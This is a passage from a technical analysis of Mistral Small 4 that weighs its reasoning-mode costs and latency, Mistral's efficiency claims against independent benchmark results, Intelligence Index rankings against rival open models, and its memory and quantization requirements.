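Artificial Analysis also uses different settings for the two modes. By default, it tests models without reasoning at a temperature of 0 and limits their answers to 16,384 tokens. It tests reasoning models at a higher temperature and allows as many tokens as the developer permits. These differences probably had little effect here, since Small 4's answers without reasoning were usually short.

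### The price of the gain

Small 4 generated about 4 million tokens on the Intelligence Index without reasoning and 52 million with it, according to a post by Artificial Analysis that OKX republished. Mistral charges $0.60 per million output tokens in both modes, so the output cost about $2.40 without reasoning and $31 with it. These totals exclude input costs and cover all the tests in the index at the time, including some that aren't in the table.

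In a conversation, users also pay for reasoning each time it is sent back to the model. Mistral tells developers to include the earlier reasoning with each new message, because removing it makes later answers significantly worse. In a ten-turn conversation with 5,000 tokens of reasoning per turn, writing the reasoning costs 3 cents. Resending it costs up to another 3.4 cents, because the first turn's reasoning is sent nine more times, the second turn's eight more times, and so on. Discounts for repeated input can reduce the cost of resending.

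Agents can have much larger input costs. The testing company Vals AI ran Small 4 with reasoning on its own tests and reports an average of $1.39 and 554 seconds per test. At its usual speed, Small 4 could generate about 100,000 output tokens in that time, which would cost 6 cents. If the two averages cover the same runs, most of the money was probably spent on input, which an agent typically sends again at every step. Vals AI gives no result without reasoning, so these figures don't show how much the switch added.

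Companies that run the model themselves can serve fewer users on the same hardware when reasoning is on, because each reasoning token takes up server time and space in the KV cache.

### The wait

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that the first token of the answer arrived after 1.6 seconds without reasoning and 14.5 seconds with it. At 179 tokens per second, the extra 13 seconds are enough for about 2,300 tokens of reasoning. Its figures are averages over prompts of about 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens and agent tasks with several turns, so a short, easy question may take much less time.

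A ninefold increase in response time is not unusual for a reasoning model. In a 2025 talk summarised by AI Engineer (2025), Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, took 4.7 seconds to complete a response, while OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini took more than 40 seconds.

An application can make the wait feel shorter by showing the reasoning as it arrives. Developers also need to set a token limit high enough for both the reasoning and the answer. One code example on Mistral's model card turns reasoning on but stops the model after 1,024 tokens. If the reasoning took 2,300 tokens, the user would see less than half of it and no answer.

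### Which requests deserve reasoning?

Suppose an online shop uses Small 4 to answer 100,000 customer messages a month. An answer without reasoning takes 300 tokens, and reasoning adds 2,300 tokens and 13 seconds. Each wrong answer costs the shop $4 in staff time. The accuracy figures below are invented.

| Type of message | Messages per month | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Extra output cost | Staff cost saved |
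|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Where is my order?" | 70,000 | 98% | 98% | $97 | $0 |
| Live chat about return rules | 20,000 | 90% | 93% | $28 | $2,400 |
| Billing disputes by email | 10,000 | 60% | 75% | $14 | $6,000 |

Reasoning is worth using for the billing disputes, because it costs $14 and saves $6,000, and nobody minds if an email takes 13 seconds longer. Using it for the order questions would make customers wait longer for answers that are no better.

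The decision is less clear for the live chat, because of the delay rather than the $28. If 3% of these customers gave up waiting and phoned the shop, at $4 per call, the whole saving would disappear.

Reasoning adds about 0.14 cents to the cost of each message, so the shop would recover the money if reasoning prevented one error in about 2,900 messages. When mistakes are expensive, token costs at Mistral's prices will rarely determine whether to use reasoning. They matter more for bulk work such as sorting millions of short texts, where an error does little harm.

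The shop would have to measure accuracy on its own messages, because gains on science questions are weak evidence of gains on billing disputes. It could run past messages through both modes and have staff mark the answers. About 150 messages per mode would usually be enough to detect the 15-point gain on billing disputes, but detecting the 3-point gain in live chat would take about 1,400 per mode.

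When a program can check the result, as with code that has to pass tests, a company can try "none" first and repeat the request with "high" only if the first attempt fails. If the first attempt succeeds 60% of the time and the token counts are the same as the shop's, the company spends about half as much on output as it would using "high" every time.

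## Are its answers as good as rivals' and shorter, as Mistral says?

Small 4's answers are shorter than those of its closest rivals, but they don't seem to be as good overall. In Artificial Analysis's tests at release, it wrote 33% to 53% fewer tokens than three models of similar size, and all three scored higher. Mistral's own comparison, on three benchmarks, is more favourable. Only one of these, AA-LCR, seems to have an independent result. Mistral reports 72% on it, while Artificial Analysis measured 44.7%.

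### Mistral's comparison

Mistral AI says Mistral Small 4 matches or beats GPT-OSS 120B with shorter answers. It bases this claim on three tests: AA-LCR (long documents), LiveCodeBench (programming) and AIME 2025 (mathematics). Its charts show each model's score and average output length in characters.

The post's text gives only a few of the numbers, and VentureBeat's launch report describes more of the charts. A dash in the table marks a result that neither text gives.

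| Test | Small 4 with reasoning | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen models | Claude Haiku without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR | 0.72; 1,600 characters | lower score | similar scores; 5,800 to 6,100 characters | – |
| LiveCodeBench | 18,700 characters | lower score; 23,600 characters | higher scores | higher score; 14,200 characters |
| AIME 2025 | – | same or lower score; longer output | – | – |

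VentureBeat doesn't name the test behind its output lengths, but it is almost certainly LiveCodeBench. Small 4's 18,700 characters are 21% fewer than GPT-OSS 120B's 23,600, and Mistral claims 20% less output on LiveCodeBench. The lengths can't come from AA-LCR, where Small 4 averaged 1,600 characters.

When both models reason, Small 4's output is 21% shorter than GPT-OSS 120B's. The most striking contrast in VentureBeat's report, 2,100 characters for Small 4 against 23,600 for GPT-OSS 120B, is a gap of 91%, but it compares Small 4 with reasoning off to a model that reasons.

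Two Qwen models, Qwen3.5 122B and Qwen3-Next 80B, beat Small 4 on LiveCodeBench. So did Anthropic's Claude Haiku without reasoning, though VentureBeat doesn't specify whether Small 4 was using reasoning. If it was, Haiku scored higher with answers 24% shorter. Otherwise, Haiku's answers were almost seven times as long as Small 4's.

Mistral doesn't give the prompts, the number of attempts per question or the rival models' reasoning settings. GPT-OSS 120B has several levels of reasoning effort, so its output length depends heavily on the level Mistral chose. Mistral AI's model card on NVIDIA's site lists the collection of the evaluation data as "Undisclosed".

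Two of the three tests are also poor at separating strong models. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Artificial Analysis has retired AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, and it dropped LiveCodeBench from its Intelligence Index in version 4.0, before Small 4 came out. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* links that version's changes to tests on which the best models had come close to perfect scores. It is easier for a model to match a rival on such a test than on a hard one.

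### Independent token counts

Artificial Analysis counted the tokens each model generated across all the tests in its Index. The figures below are from its release post, which OKX republished.

| Model, with reasoning | Output tokens | Small 4's output compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 52 million | |
| GPT-OSS 120B (high effort) | 78 million | 33% less |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 91 million | 43% less |
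| NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super | 110 million | 53% less |

These counts support the claim of shorter output, and the gap with GPT-OSS 120B is even larger than the one Mistral reports for LiveCodeBench. Qwen3.5 122B wrote only 1.75 times as much as Small 4, compared with the 3.5 to 4 times that Mistral found on AA-LCR. But all three rivals had higher Index scores, including GPT-OSS 120B, which Small 4 matches or beats in Mistral's tests.

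Mistral counts characters and Artificial Analysis counts tokens, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable. Developers divide text into tokens differently, so the same paragraph may be 100 tokens for one model and 120 for another. Characters are a fairer measure of how much a model writes, but the cost of an answer and the time it takes depend on the number of tokens.

Whether the model's output counts as short also depends on which models it is compared with. In April, Artificial Analysis described the same 52 million tokens as "somewhat higher than average", because the median for open-weight models of similar size was 15 million. That group included models that don't reason, which write much less.

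On the newer Index tests of November 2026, Small 4 scored close to the median for models of its size and wrote 37% as much as the median model. The similar scores make this better evidence for Mistral's claim than the release figures.

The count is still weak evidence of efficiency, because Artificial Analysis gives both Small 4 and the median model an Index score of only 4. Models that score this low fail most of the tasks, so the count largely reflects how much they write before failing. In AA-Briefcase, one of the tests, a model works on a business project for up to 500 turns and can abandon the task if it decides the task is impossible. A model that gives up or submits poor work early will look concise, and the published totals don't separate successful attempts from failed ones.

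### Two very different scores on AA-LCR

Artificial Analysis's Long Context Reasoning test (AA-LCR) has 100 questions, each with a set of documents that averages about 100,000 tokens. According to its Hugging Face page, 63 of the questions are about company documents, and the others cover material such as legal texts, government consultations and academic papers.

One question asks for the adjusted earnings of the company whose operating income fell by 13.5% from the previous quarter. A model has to identify the company and quarter, then find the adjusted earnings for that quarter. The answer is "Equinix, $901 million". A second language model compares each response with the official answer and marks it correct or incorrect.

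The test is hard for people too. Human testers typically got 40% to 60% of the questions right on their first attempt, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). OpenAI's o3, the best model when the test launched in August 2025, got 69%.

Both of Small 4's scores appear in more than one place:

- **Mistral's 0.72** is in the launch post and on the Mistral AI model card. LLM Stats' *AA-LCR* lists it as 0.712, which would round to 0.71.
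- **Artificial Analysis's 44.7%** with reasoning comes from Dataconomy's copy of its data, and Design for Online's copy from May also gives a figure between 44% and 45%. Without reasoning, the score was 21.3%, according to both Dataconomy and LLMBase.

The two scores with reasoning on differ by about 27 points. With 100 questions, a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 comparisons. A mix-up between modes can't explain it either, because Small 4 scored even lower with reasoning off.

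A change in the test is also an unlikely explanation. In August, months after both scores appeared, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the model that marks the answers. Version 1.1 of AA-LCR uses this new model, adds instructions for the model being tested and corrects 16 official answers. Even if Mistral had found and fixed the same 16 errors in March, the corrections could have added at most 16 points.

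Several other explanations are possible:

- **Different instructions.** Artificial Analysis originally gave models the documents and the question with little guidance on how to answer. If Mistral explained the expected form of the answer, Small 4 may have lost fewer points for incomplete or badly formatted responses.
- **A more lenient marker.** Mistral may have used another model, or another prompt, to decide which answers were correct.
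- **More than one attempt.** Artificial Analysis averages over single attempts. If a model has a 44.7% chance on each question and gets two independent attempts, it will answer about 69% of the questions correctly at least once. There is no sign that Mistral counted this way.
- **A fault in the service.** Artificial Analysis tested Small 4 through Mistral's API, the only one available at release. A problem with long prompts there could have lowered the score. The May copy shows no improvement, but Artificial Analysis may not have repeated the test by then.

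Neither Mistral nor Artificial Analysis has published anything that confirms any of these explanations for the conflict. Artificial Analysis's figure is better for comparing models because the firm designed the test, publishes its method and applies the same procedure to every model. Mistral's figure would make Small 4 exceptionally good for its size. On LLM Stats, where developers reported all 13 results themselves, it puts Small 4 first, ahead of Kimi K2.5, with a trillion parameters, and a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion.

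Anyone could help settle the matter, because the questions, documents, prompt, marking instructions and Small 4's weights are all public. One run through Mistral's API would use roughly 10 million input tokens, which cost about $1.50.

The dispute also affects the claim about length. Mistral sensibly compares how much Small 4 and Qwen write at roughly the same score. If Small 4's real score is closer to 45%, the two models' scores may not be similar, and its answers may be short partly because it stops before checking enough of the documents. Short answers alone don't prove this, because longer reasoning doesn't always lead to a higher AA-LCR score. In the 2025 results, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, beat the reasoning model DeepSeek R1.

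### When a shorter answer saves money

In its launch post, Mistral calls performance per token "a key metric for model selection", arguing that a model that reaches the same quality with fewer tokens costs less and responds faster. That is true when the quality is the same, but dividing a score by a token count doesn't show whether it is.

Dividing a test score by the number of tokens written favours very short answers, because the first points on a test are often easy to get, while the last ones take much more work. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a program that always writes "A" gets about 25% with one token per question, or 25 points per token. A model that gets 77% with 2,000 tokens per question gets 0.04 points per token. By this measure the program is about 650 times better, although it ignores the questions. Small 4 would also look about nine times better with reasoning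 off than on.

The cost per correct answer is a more useful figure. The example below uses 1,000 questions, each with 100,000 tokens of documents, as in AA-LCR. At an assumed four characters per token, Small 4's 1,600 characters are 400 tokens and a typical Qwen answer of 6,000 characters is 1,500. The rival's 72% is also assumed, because Mistral says the Qwen models performed comparably.

| Model | Input cost | Output cost | Correct answers | Cost per correct answer |
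|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small 4, with Mistral's score | $15.00 | $0.24 | 720 | 2.1 cents |
| Small 4, with Artificial Analysis's score | $15.00 | $0.24 | 447 | 3.4 cents |
| Rival with longer answers, same prices | $15.00 | $0.90 | 720 | 2.2 cents |
| The same rival at Qwen3.5 122B's prices | $40.00 | $4.80 | 720 | 6.2 cents |

Small 4's shorter answers save only 66 cents per 1,000 questions here, or 4% of the total cost, because nearly all the money goes on reading the documents. The time saved is more noticeable. At 179 tokens per second, Small 4 would finish about six seconds sooner than if it wrote 1,500 tokens.

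If Small 4 scores 44.7% instead of 72%, each correct answer costs 61% more, which far outweighs the saving from shorter answers. Even at the lower score, Small 4 would be cheaper per correct answer than Qwen3.5 122B, which LLM Stats lists at $0.40 per million input tokens and $3.20 per million output tokens. That advantage comes mainly from Mistral's low prices and only slightly from shorter answers.

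Even the cost per correct answer leaves out the harm from wrong answers and the effort of spotting them. At 44.7%, Small 4 would make 553 errors in 1,000 questions, while a rival at 72% would make 280. The rival would cost about $30 more at Qwen's prices, so it is cheaper overall if each error costs more than about 11 cents. Having an analyst spend one minute correcting a wrong figure costs more than that.

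## How does it rank in independent tests?

At its release in March 2026, Small 4 was much better than the Small model it replaced, but it scored below other open models of its size on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The gap has since grown, and by October several newer models with about 120 billion parameters scored more than twice as high. Small 4's Index score fell from 27 in March to 4 in November because Artificial Analysis replaced the tests with harder ones.

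### Results at release

The Index is a weighted average of several tests, with a maximum of 100. The table gives the scores from Artificial Analysis's release post, which OKX republished, and adds three individual tests. Two of these, GDPval-AA and AA-Omniscience, also count towards the Index. A dash means the post doesn't give a score.

| Model | Intelligence Index 4.0 | GDPval-AA (office work) | MMMU-Pro (images) | AA-Omniscience (facts and guessing) |
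|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral Small 4, with reasoning** | 27 | 871 | 57% | −30 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 15 | 339 | – | – |
| Mistral Large 3 | 23 | 880 | 56% | – |
| GPT-OSS 120B (high effort) | 33 | 962 | no image input | −50 |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super | 36 | 1,021 | no image input | −42 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 42 | 1,130 | 75% | −40 |

Small 4 scored 12 points higher than its predecessor and beat Mistral Large 3, which has more than five times as many parameters. It needed reasoning to do this, and scored only 19 with reasoning off. All three rivals of similar size scored 6 to 15 points higher, including GPT-OSS 120B, which was by then seven months old.

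**GDPval-AA** uses 220 tasks that OpenAI collected from 44 occupations. A model works on each task with tools such as a web search and a place to run code, and hands in files such as a report or a spreadsheet. Another language model then compares the work of two models on the same task and picks the better one. Artificial Analysis turns these wins and losses into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. On the usual Elo scale, a model with rating A beats one with rating B with probability

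1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Based on these Elo ratings, Small 4 would win about 18% of comparisons with Qwen3.5 122B, 30% with Nemotron 3 Super, 37% with GPT-OSS 120B, 49% with Large 3 and 96% with Small 3.2. Only the differences between ratings matter, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would change none of these percentages. For the same reason, the comparison in the release post, that Small 4's rating is more than double Small 3.2's, has no meaning.

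In March, a single model from Google's Gemini family judged all the comparisons, so any bias it had toward certain kinds of documents could have affected the ratings. Artificial Analysis switched to a panel of three judges in June.

**MMMU-Pro** has 1,730 multiple-choice questions about images, with ten options each, so guessing would score about 10%. With that many questions, chance can move a score by a point, so Small 4's one-point lead over Large 3 means little. It trails Qwen3.5 122B by 18 points, which is far too many to be chance. The other two rivals have no score because they don't accept images, which matters to anyone who needs a model to read scanned forms or charts.

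### What a score of −30 on Omniscience means

AA-Omniscience is the only test in the table on which Small 4 beat all three rivals. In March it consisted of 6,000 factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. A model can decline to answer without lowering its score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

The score mixes how much a model knows with how readily it guesses. Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which covers only the guessing. It takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and gives the share on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Three invented models show how different this rate can be at the same score:

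| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Omniscience score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | 50% | −30 | 44% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 30% | −30 | 62.5% |
| C | 30% | 60% | 10% | −30 | 86% |

The release post lists Small 4's −30 under the heading "Lower hallucination rate than peer models of similar size" but gives no hallucination rates. A score of −30 is compatible with any rate from 30% to 100%, and Qwen3.5 122B's −40 with any from 40% to 100%. If both models answered the same number of questions correctly, Small 4 gave fewer wrong answers and so had the lower rate. But if Small 4 got 25% right and 55% wrong, and Qwen got 15% right and 55% wrong, their scores would still be −30 and −40, and Small 4 would have the higher rate, 73% to Qwen's 65%.

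All four models scored below 0, which is what a program would score by declining every question. Small 4 gave many more wrong answers than right ones, so its lead on this test is no reason to trust it to recall facts accurately.

### Why 27 became 4

Artificial Analysis rebuilt the Index several times in 2026, but two of its comparisons of open models with 40 to 150 billion parameters preserve scores from earlier versions. The Spanish-language *Comparación de modelos de IA medianos con pesos abiertos (40B-150B)* has the scores for version 4.1, and the Japanese-language *中規模オープンウェイトAIモデルの比較(40B~150B)* has those for version 4.3.2. The score for version 5.0 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Mistral Small 4 vs Qwen3.5 397B A17B*. All scores are for models with reasoning turned on.

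| Index version | In use in 2026 | Small 4 | GPT-OSS 120B | Nemotron 3 Super | Qwen3.5 122B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January to June | 27 | 33 | 36 | 42 |
| 4.1 | June to August | 20 | 24 | 25 | 32 |
| 4.3.2 | September to October | 11 | 12 | – | 16 |
| 5.0 | October to November | 4 | – | – | – |

Small 4's score fell 59% between versions 4.0 and 4.3.2 of the test, while Qwen3.5 122B's fell 62% and GPT-OSS 120B's fell 64%. If Small 4 itself had deteriorated, its score would have fallen much further than the others.

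The main changes, according to Artificial Analysis, were these:

- **June (4.1).** It dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, and replaced Terminal-Bench Hard and τ²-Bench Telecom with harder successors.
- **September (4.2 and 4.3).** It dropped the science test GPQA Diamond and replaced the two successors yet again. It also added AA-Briefcase, which consists of long business projects, and GDP.pdf, which tests work with long documents.
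- **October (5.0).** It dropped GDPval-AA, the coding test SciCode and the long-document test AA-LCR. It added new tests of coding and scientific research, switched to a harder set of physics problems, and revised the questions in Humanity's Last Exam and AA-Omniscience.

Version 4.0 had ten tests, and none of them remains in the Index in its original form.

More than 11 of Small 4's 20 points on the Index came from four tests, and version 5.0 includes only one of them, Humanity's Last Exam, in a revised edition. These figures combine the weights that Artificial Analysis (2026) published for version 4.1 with Small 4's scores from April, reported by Dataconomy. GPQA Diamond had a weight of 6%, and Small 4 scored 76.9% on it, which contributed 4.6 points. SciCode contributed 3.0 points, AA-LCR 2.7 and Humanity's Last Exam 1.1.

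Artificial Analysis makes these changes mainly to distinguish between the best models. It dropped IFBench because the leading models' scores had become too similar. When it announced version 4.3, it said it also wanted to use more tests with private questions or answers, so that developers can't train their models on them. Scores had already dropped in a similar change in January, before Small 4 came out. When version 4.0 replaced version 3, the top models fell to 50 or below, VentureBeat reported.

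Harder tests are less useful for comparing models like Small 4. Qwen3.5 122B led Small 4 by 15 points on version 4.0 but by 5 on version 4.3.2, while GPT-OSS 120B's lead shrank from 6 points to 1. The gaps narrowed because all three models' scores fell closer to zero. Small differences between such low scores are also unreliable. On version 4.3.2, Qwen3.5 122B scored 16 with reasoning and 18 without it, although reasoning had improved its score on version 4.1.

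### What version 5.0 tests

Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each make up a quarter of the current Index score. Version 5.0.1, in use since November, differs from 5.0 only in how it grades the physics problems.

| Test | What a model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Produce the files for 91 tasks in four business projects, each lasting several weeks | 15% |
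| AutomationBench-AA | Carry out 657 office workflows in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail and Salesforce | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Answer 100 professional questions from 4,592 pages of documents | 5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Make 132 changes to open-source software that its maintainers would accept | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete 66 technical tasks by typing computer commands | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Complete 70 tasks from scientific research in the same way | 15% |
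| CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve 40 research-level physics problems | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answer 3,000 factual questions, or decline | 15% |
| HLE-Diamond | Answer 1,000 expert questions from many fields | 10% |

Several of these tests give no credit for work that is nearly right. In both Terminal-Bench tests, a task counts only if the result passes every check. An answer in GDP.pdf has to meet all the criteria for its question. In AutomationBench-AA, a model gets zero if it completes a workflow but breaks one of its rules, for instance by changing a record it should have left alone. Artificial Analysis made the physics test harder by starting with 70 problems and removing the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts.

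Small 4's score of 4 matches the median that Artificial Analysis gives for open models of its size, a class that includes many older models and models without reasoning. But 4 is so close to the bottom of the scale that matching the median means very little. AA-Omniscience adds up to 5 points for not giving wrong answers, separately from its points for correct ones, so under the published formula a program that declined every factual question and failed everything else would score 5.

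Artificial Analysis also calculates scores for particular fields, and Small 4's are slightly higher than its overall score of 4. On version 5.0, it gets 12 for finance, 12 for law, 9 for healthcare and 7 for business strategy. The finance and law scores use only the five tests from the knowledge-work and general categories, which make up half of the Index. An average of 8 on that half would produce an overall score of 4 even with zero on the other half, coding and science, so Small 4 probably scores close to zero there.

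Mistral's flagship, the trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4, scores 26 on version 5.0, according to Raschka (2026), with about 41 for knowledge work, 32 for general knowledge, 19 for coding and 13 for science. Small 4 scores 4 on the same version. Its score of 27 from March is from a different version, so it can't be compared with Large 4's 26.

### Vals AI's result

Vals AI ranks Small 4 even lower. Small 4 scored 29.07%, with a margin of 1.6 points, on the composite Vals Index and came 34th of 35 models. Vals AI also ranks it last of 43 models on one benchmark and 56th of 61 on another.

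Vals AI turned reasoning on, used the temperature that Mistral recommends and let the model write up to 256,000 tokens, so neither the wrong mode nor a short limit explains the result. But a rank depends on which models are listed, and this list includes closed models as well as open ones. A cheap model with 6.5 billion active parameters could easily finish near the bottom and still be a reasonable choice for its price. The 29% can't be compared with any of Artificial Analysis's figures, because the two firms use different tests and combine the results differently.

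Vals, which runs its own tests, also found Small 4 weak compared with the models that companies might otherwise choose, so the low Index scores aren't just a result of Artificial Analysis's methods. Neither composite score measures whether people like Small 4's answers, which may matter more for a chat assistant.

### Newer models of similar size

Version 4.3.2 of the Index is the best one for comparing Small 4 with later rivals, because few of them have a score on version 5.0 yet. When Raschka updated his gallery at the start of November, only 15 of its 110 models had one.

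The table lists blended prices per million tokens. They assume that for every token a model writes, it reads two new tokens and seven that the server has already processed, which cost less.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Index 4.3.2 | Blended price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 120 billion | 12 billion | 26 | $0.1 |
| Ling 3.0 Flash VL | 124 billion | 5.5 billion | 25 | – |
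| Ling 3.0 Flash Fin | 124 billion | 5.1 billion | 23 | – |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | 74 billion | 9 billion | 21 | – |
| Qwen3.5 122B, with reasoning | 125 billion | 10 billion | 16 | $0.7 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 128 billion | 128 billion | 14 | $1.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B (high effort) | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 12 | $0.2 |
| **Mistral Small 4, with reasoning** | 119 billion | 6.5 billion | 11 | $0.1 |

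The two Ling models are variants of Ling 3.0 Flash, which InclusionAI released in August. They have almost the same total size as Small 4 and slightly fewer active parameters, but score more than twice as high. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the October model that adds image input to Nemotron 3 Super, scores one point higher than the better Ling variant but has about twice as many active parameters.

The strongest rival is probably Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Alibaba released on 26 August to preview its next-generation design. It scores 40 in Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*, 8 points more than the closed Claude model. This score is from version 4.3 or its first minor update, while Small 4's 11 is from 4.3.2. The tests and weights are the same, and the later version changed only how Artificial Analysis fits the Elo ratings for two tests,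 which together make up 25% of the Index. Even if the new method moved both of a model's ratings by 100 points, its Index score would change by only 1.25, too little to explain the 29-point gap.

Flash-Next also beats Small 4 on AA-Omniscience, which had been Small 4's strong point, scoring −10 compared with Small 4's −30 in March. On Humanity's Last Exam, Flash-Next scores 38%, compared with 9.5% for Small 4. In August, Artificial Analysis changed the model that marks both tests, but it reports that the change raised scores only slightly (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

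Flash-Next is usually listed as having 125 billion parameters in total and 6 billion active, which makes it look about the same size as Small 4. As SemiAnalysis explains, these figures leave out a 51-billion-parameter table in which the model looks up short sequences of tokens. Including the table, the total is 176 billion, almost 50% more than Small 4. The table takes up memory but adds little computation per token, because lookups require very little calculation.

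Artificial Analysis has since introduced a second scale, the Progress Index, that should make comparisons over time easier. It estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, much as some school exams do to keep marks comparable from year to year. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Medium Open Source AI Models (40B-150B)* lists twelve models, but not Small 4. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL leads with 284 points, followed by the two Ling variants with 281 and 279. Qwen3.5 122B has 261, GPT-OSS 120B has 240, and the lowest-scoring model has 221.

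### Total size, active size or price?

Which of these comparisons is fairest depends on what limits the user.

People who run a model on their own hardware usually have a fixed amount of memory, so the model's total size determines whether it fits. Small 4 scores badly for its size. Willison (2026) reported on 17 August that Qwen 3.8 27B, a dense model with less than a quarter of Small 4's parameters, had scored 52 on the Index. Artificial Analysis gave Small 4 a score of 20 on the version then in use. Even Flash-Next, with its extra table, can fit on a desktop computer. Willison (2026, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*) ran heavily compressed copies of 72.5 and 78.9 gigabytes on a DGX Spark, the machine on which hobbyists had measured Small 4's speed.

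Mistral could reply that total size is the wrong measure for a mixture of experts, since the design uses more memory to reduce calculation. Qwen 3.8 27B uses about four times as many parameters per token as Small 4. Two of Small 4's rivals from March, Qwen3.5 122B and Nemotron 3 Super, also use more parameters per token (10 and 12 billion), which may explain part of their lead. The argument is stronger still against Mistral's own Medium 3.5, because Small 4 got two thirds of its score on version 4.1 (20 against 30) with about a twentieth of the calculation per token.

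GPT-OSS 120B was older than Small 4 and used fewer active parameters, but scored higher. The Ling models have since outscored Small 4 by a much wider margin. In November, Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, which scores 20 on version 5 of the Index, compared with 4 for Small 4. Inkling 2 Mini has 26.4 billion parameters and runs some of its layers three times for each token. According to Raschka, it uses 5.4 billion parameters per token, counting every repetition, so it needs less memory and less computation than Small 4.

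Neither kind of size matters to customers who use a model through an API. For them, Small 4's best selling point is its low price per token, and at release it was cheap for what it could do. By autumn, however, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had more than twice the score at about the same blended price, and Flash-Next cost slightly less per token than Small 4.

The price per token can mislead, though, because models need different numbers of tokens. Artificial Analysis puts the average cost of an Index task at $0.37 for Flash-Next and, in *Mistral Small 4 vs. Nova 2.0 Pro Preview*, at $0.02 for Small 4 on almost the same tests. Flash-Next writes about 108,000 tokens per task, but these cost only about 5 cents. Most of the rest probably pays for rereading its earlier work at each step of a long task. Customers get much more for the higher price if they need the harder tasks done, but not if they only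 want to sort emails.

Small 4 isn't always the cheapest model per task. On version 4.1.1, it scored 20 at $0.10 per task, while the closed model Grok 4.3 at high effort scored 38 at $0.15. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, had scored 44 on version 4.1 at $0.04 per task. Providers set their own prices and discounts, so a model thirteen times the size of Small 4 can cost less to use.

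## What does it take to run the model, and what does its licence allow?

The standard version of Small 4 takes about 121 GB of memory for its parameters, so in practice it needs two data-centre processors. A compressed version takes about 71 GB and runs on some desktop machines. The Apache 2.0 licence allows almost any use, including commercial use. Mistral has disclosed little about the training data, and its launch post and model card contain no safety results.

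### From 239 GB to 71 GB

Mistral distributes Small 4 in FP8, which uses one byte per parameter. According to vLLM, the image encoder, the projector and the output layer stay at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter. If the embedding layer does too, the model's 119.4 billion parameters take up about 121 GB, compared with 239 GB if all of them were stored at 16 bits.

Mistral also offers a version in NVFP4, a 4-bit format from NVIDIA. Sixteen parameters share a scale, and each 4-bit code stands for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. With a scale of 0.01, four parameters would change as follows:

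| Original parameter | Divided by the scale | Nearest code | Value the model uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.010 |
| −0.031 | −3.1 | −3 | −0.030 |
| 0.060 | 6 | 6 | 0.060 |
| 0.004 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

The scale takes 8 bits, so the average is 4.5 bits per parameter. FP8 can represent about 250 different values instead of 15, so it rounds much less.

*The Fastest and Cheapest 120B LLM?* (Marie, 2026) reports that the NVFP4 download is 70.8 GB and that the compression applies mostly to the experts. This size matches the parameter count, since the experts' 116.9 billion parameters take 65.7 GB at 4.5 bits each and the other 2.5 billion take 5.1 GB at 16 bits each.

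Other sources give 60 or 66 GB for the same version. The 60 GB in SGLang's guide seems to be just 119 billion parameters at half a byte each. The 66 GB in *Running Mistral Small 4 (119B MoE) on DGX Spark with SGLang* is probably 66 GiB, which is 70.8 GB.

The server also needs working memory for temporary results and the KV cache, which takes up to 5.6 GiB per conversation.

### Why the download is 242 GB

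Mistral AI's launch-day model card states that the weights are stored in FP8. Marie describes the 242 GB download that Willison noted that day as a 16-bit model, and it is about the right size for one. But the download most likely contains the same FP8 weights twice, in two file layouts for different programs. Two copies of 121 GB make 242 GB, whereas a single 16-bit copy would be about 3 GB smaller.

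Mistral has published two sets of weights for other models. The file list for Medium 3.5 shows two sets of 133.6 GB each, one with file names beginning "consolidated" and the other "model". The page for Small 3, *Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct-2501*, lists 94.3 GB in total, twice the 47.1 GB of its "consolidated" file. The example code on Small 4's launch-day card downloads only the "model" files, which would make sense if they were a complete set.

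If this is right, users can halve the download by choosing one set of weights. Two DGX Sparks, with 128 GB each, could also together hold the 121 GB that the model needs, contrary to *Running Mistral Small 4 119B NVFP4 on NVIDIA DGX Spark (GB10)* (2026), an NVIDIA forum thread in which a user reasoned that 242 GB of weights would be too much for them.

### What the 4-bit version loses

Mistral AI recommends FP8 for the best accuracy and NVFP4 for higher throughput and lower memory use. For NVFP4, it warns "Expect lower performance on long context" but gives no figures. The drop may occur because rounding errors slightly change the attention scores. A long text contains many more tokens, so a small change is more likely to shift attention to the wrong one.

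Engineers from vLLM and Red Hat helped make the NVFP4 version, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B NVFP4*. They compressed the finished model rather than training it at 4 bits. The format also rounds the intermediate results that pass through the experts, which can speed up calculation but adds more error.

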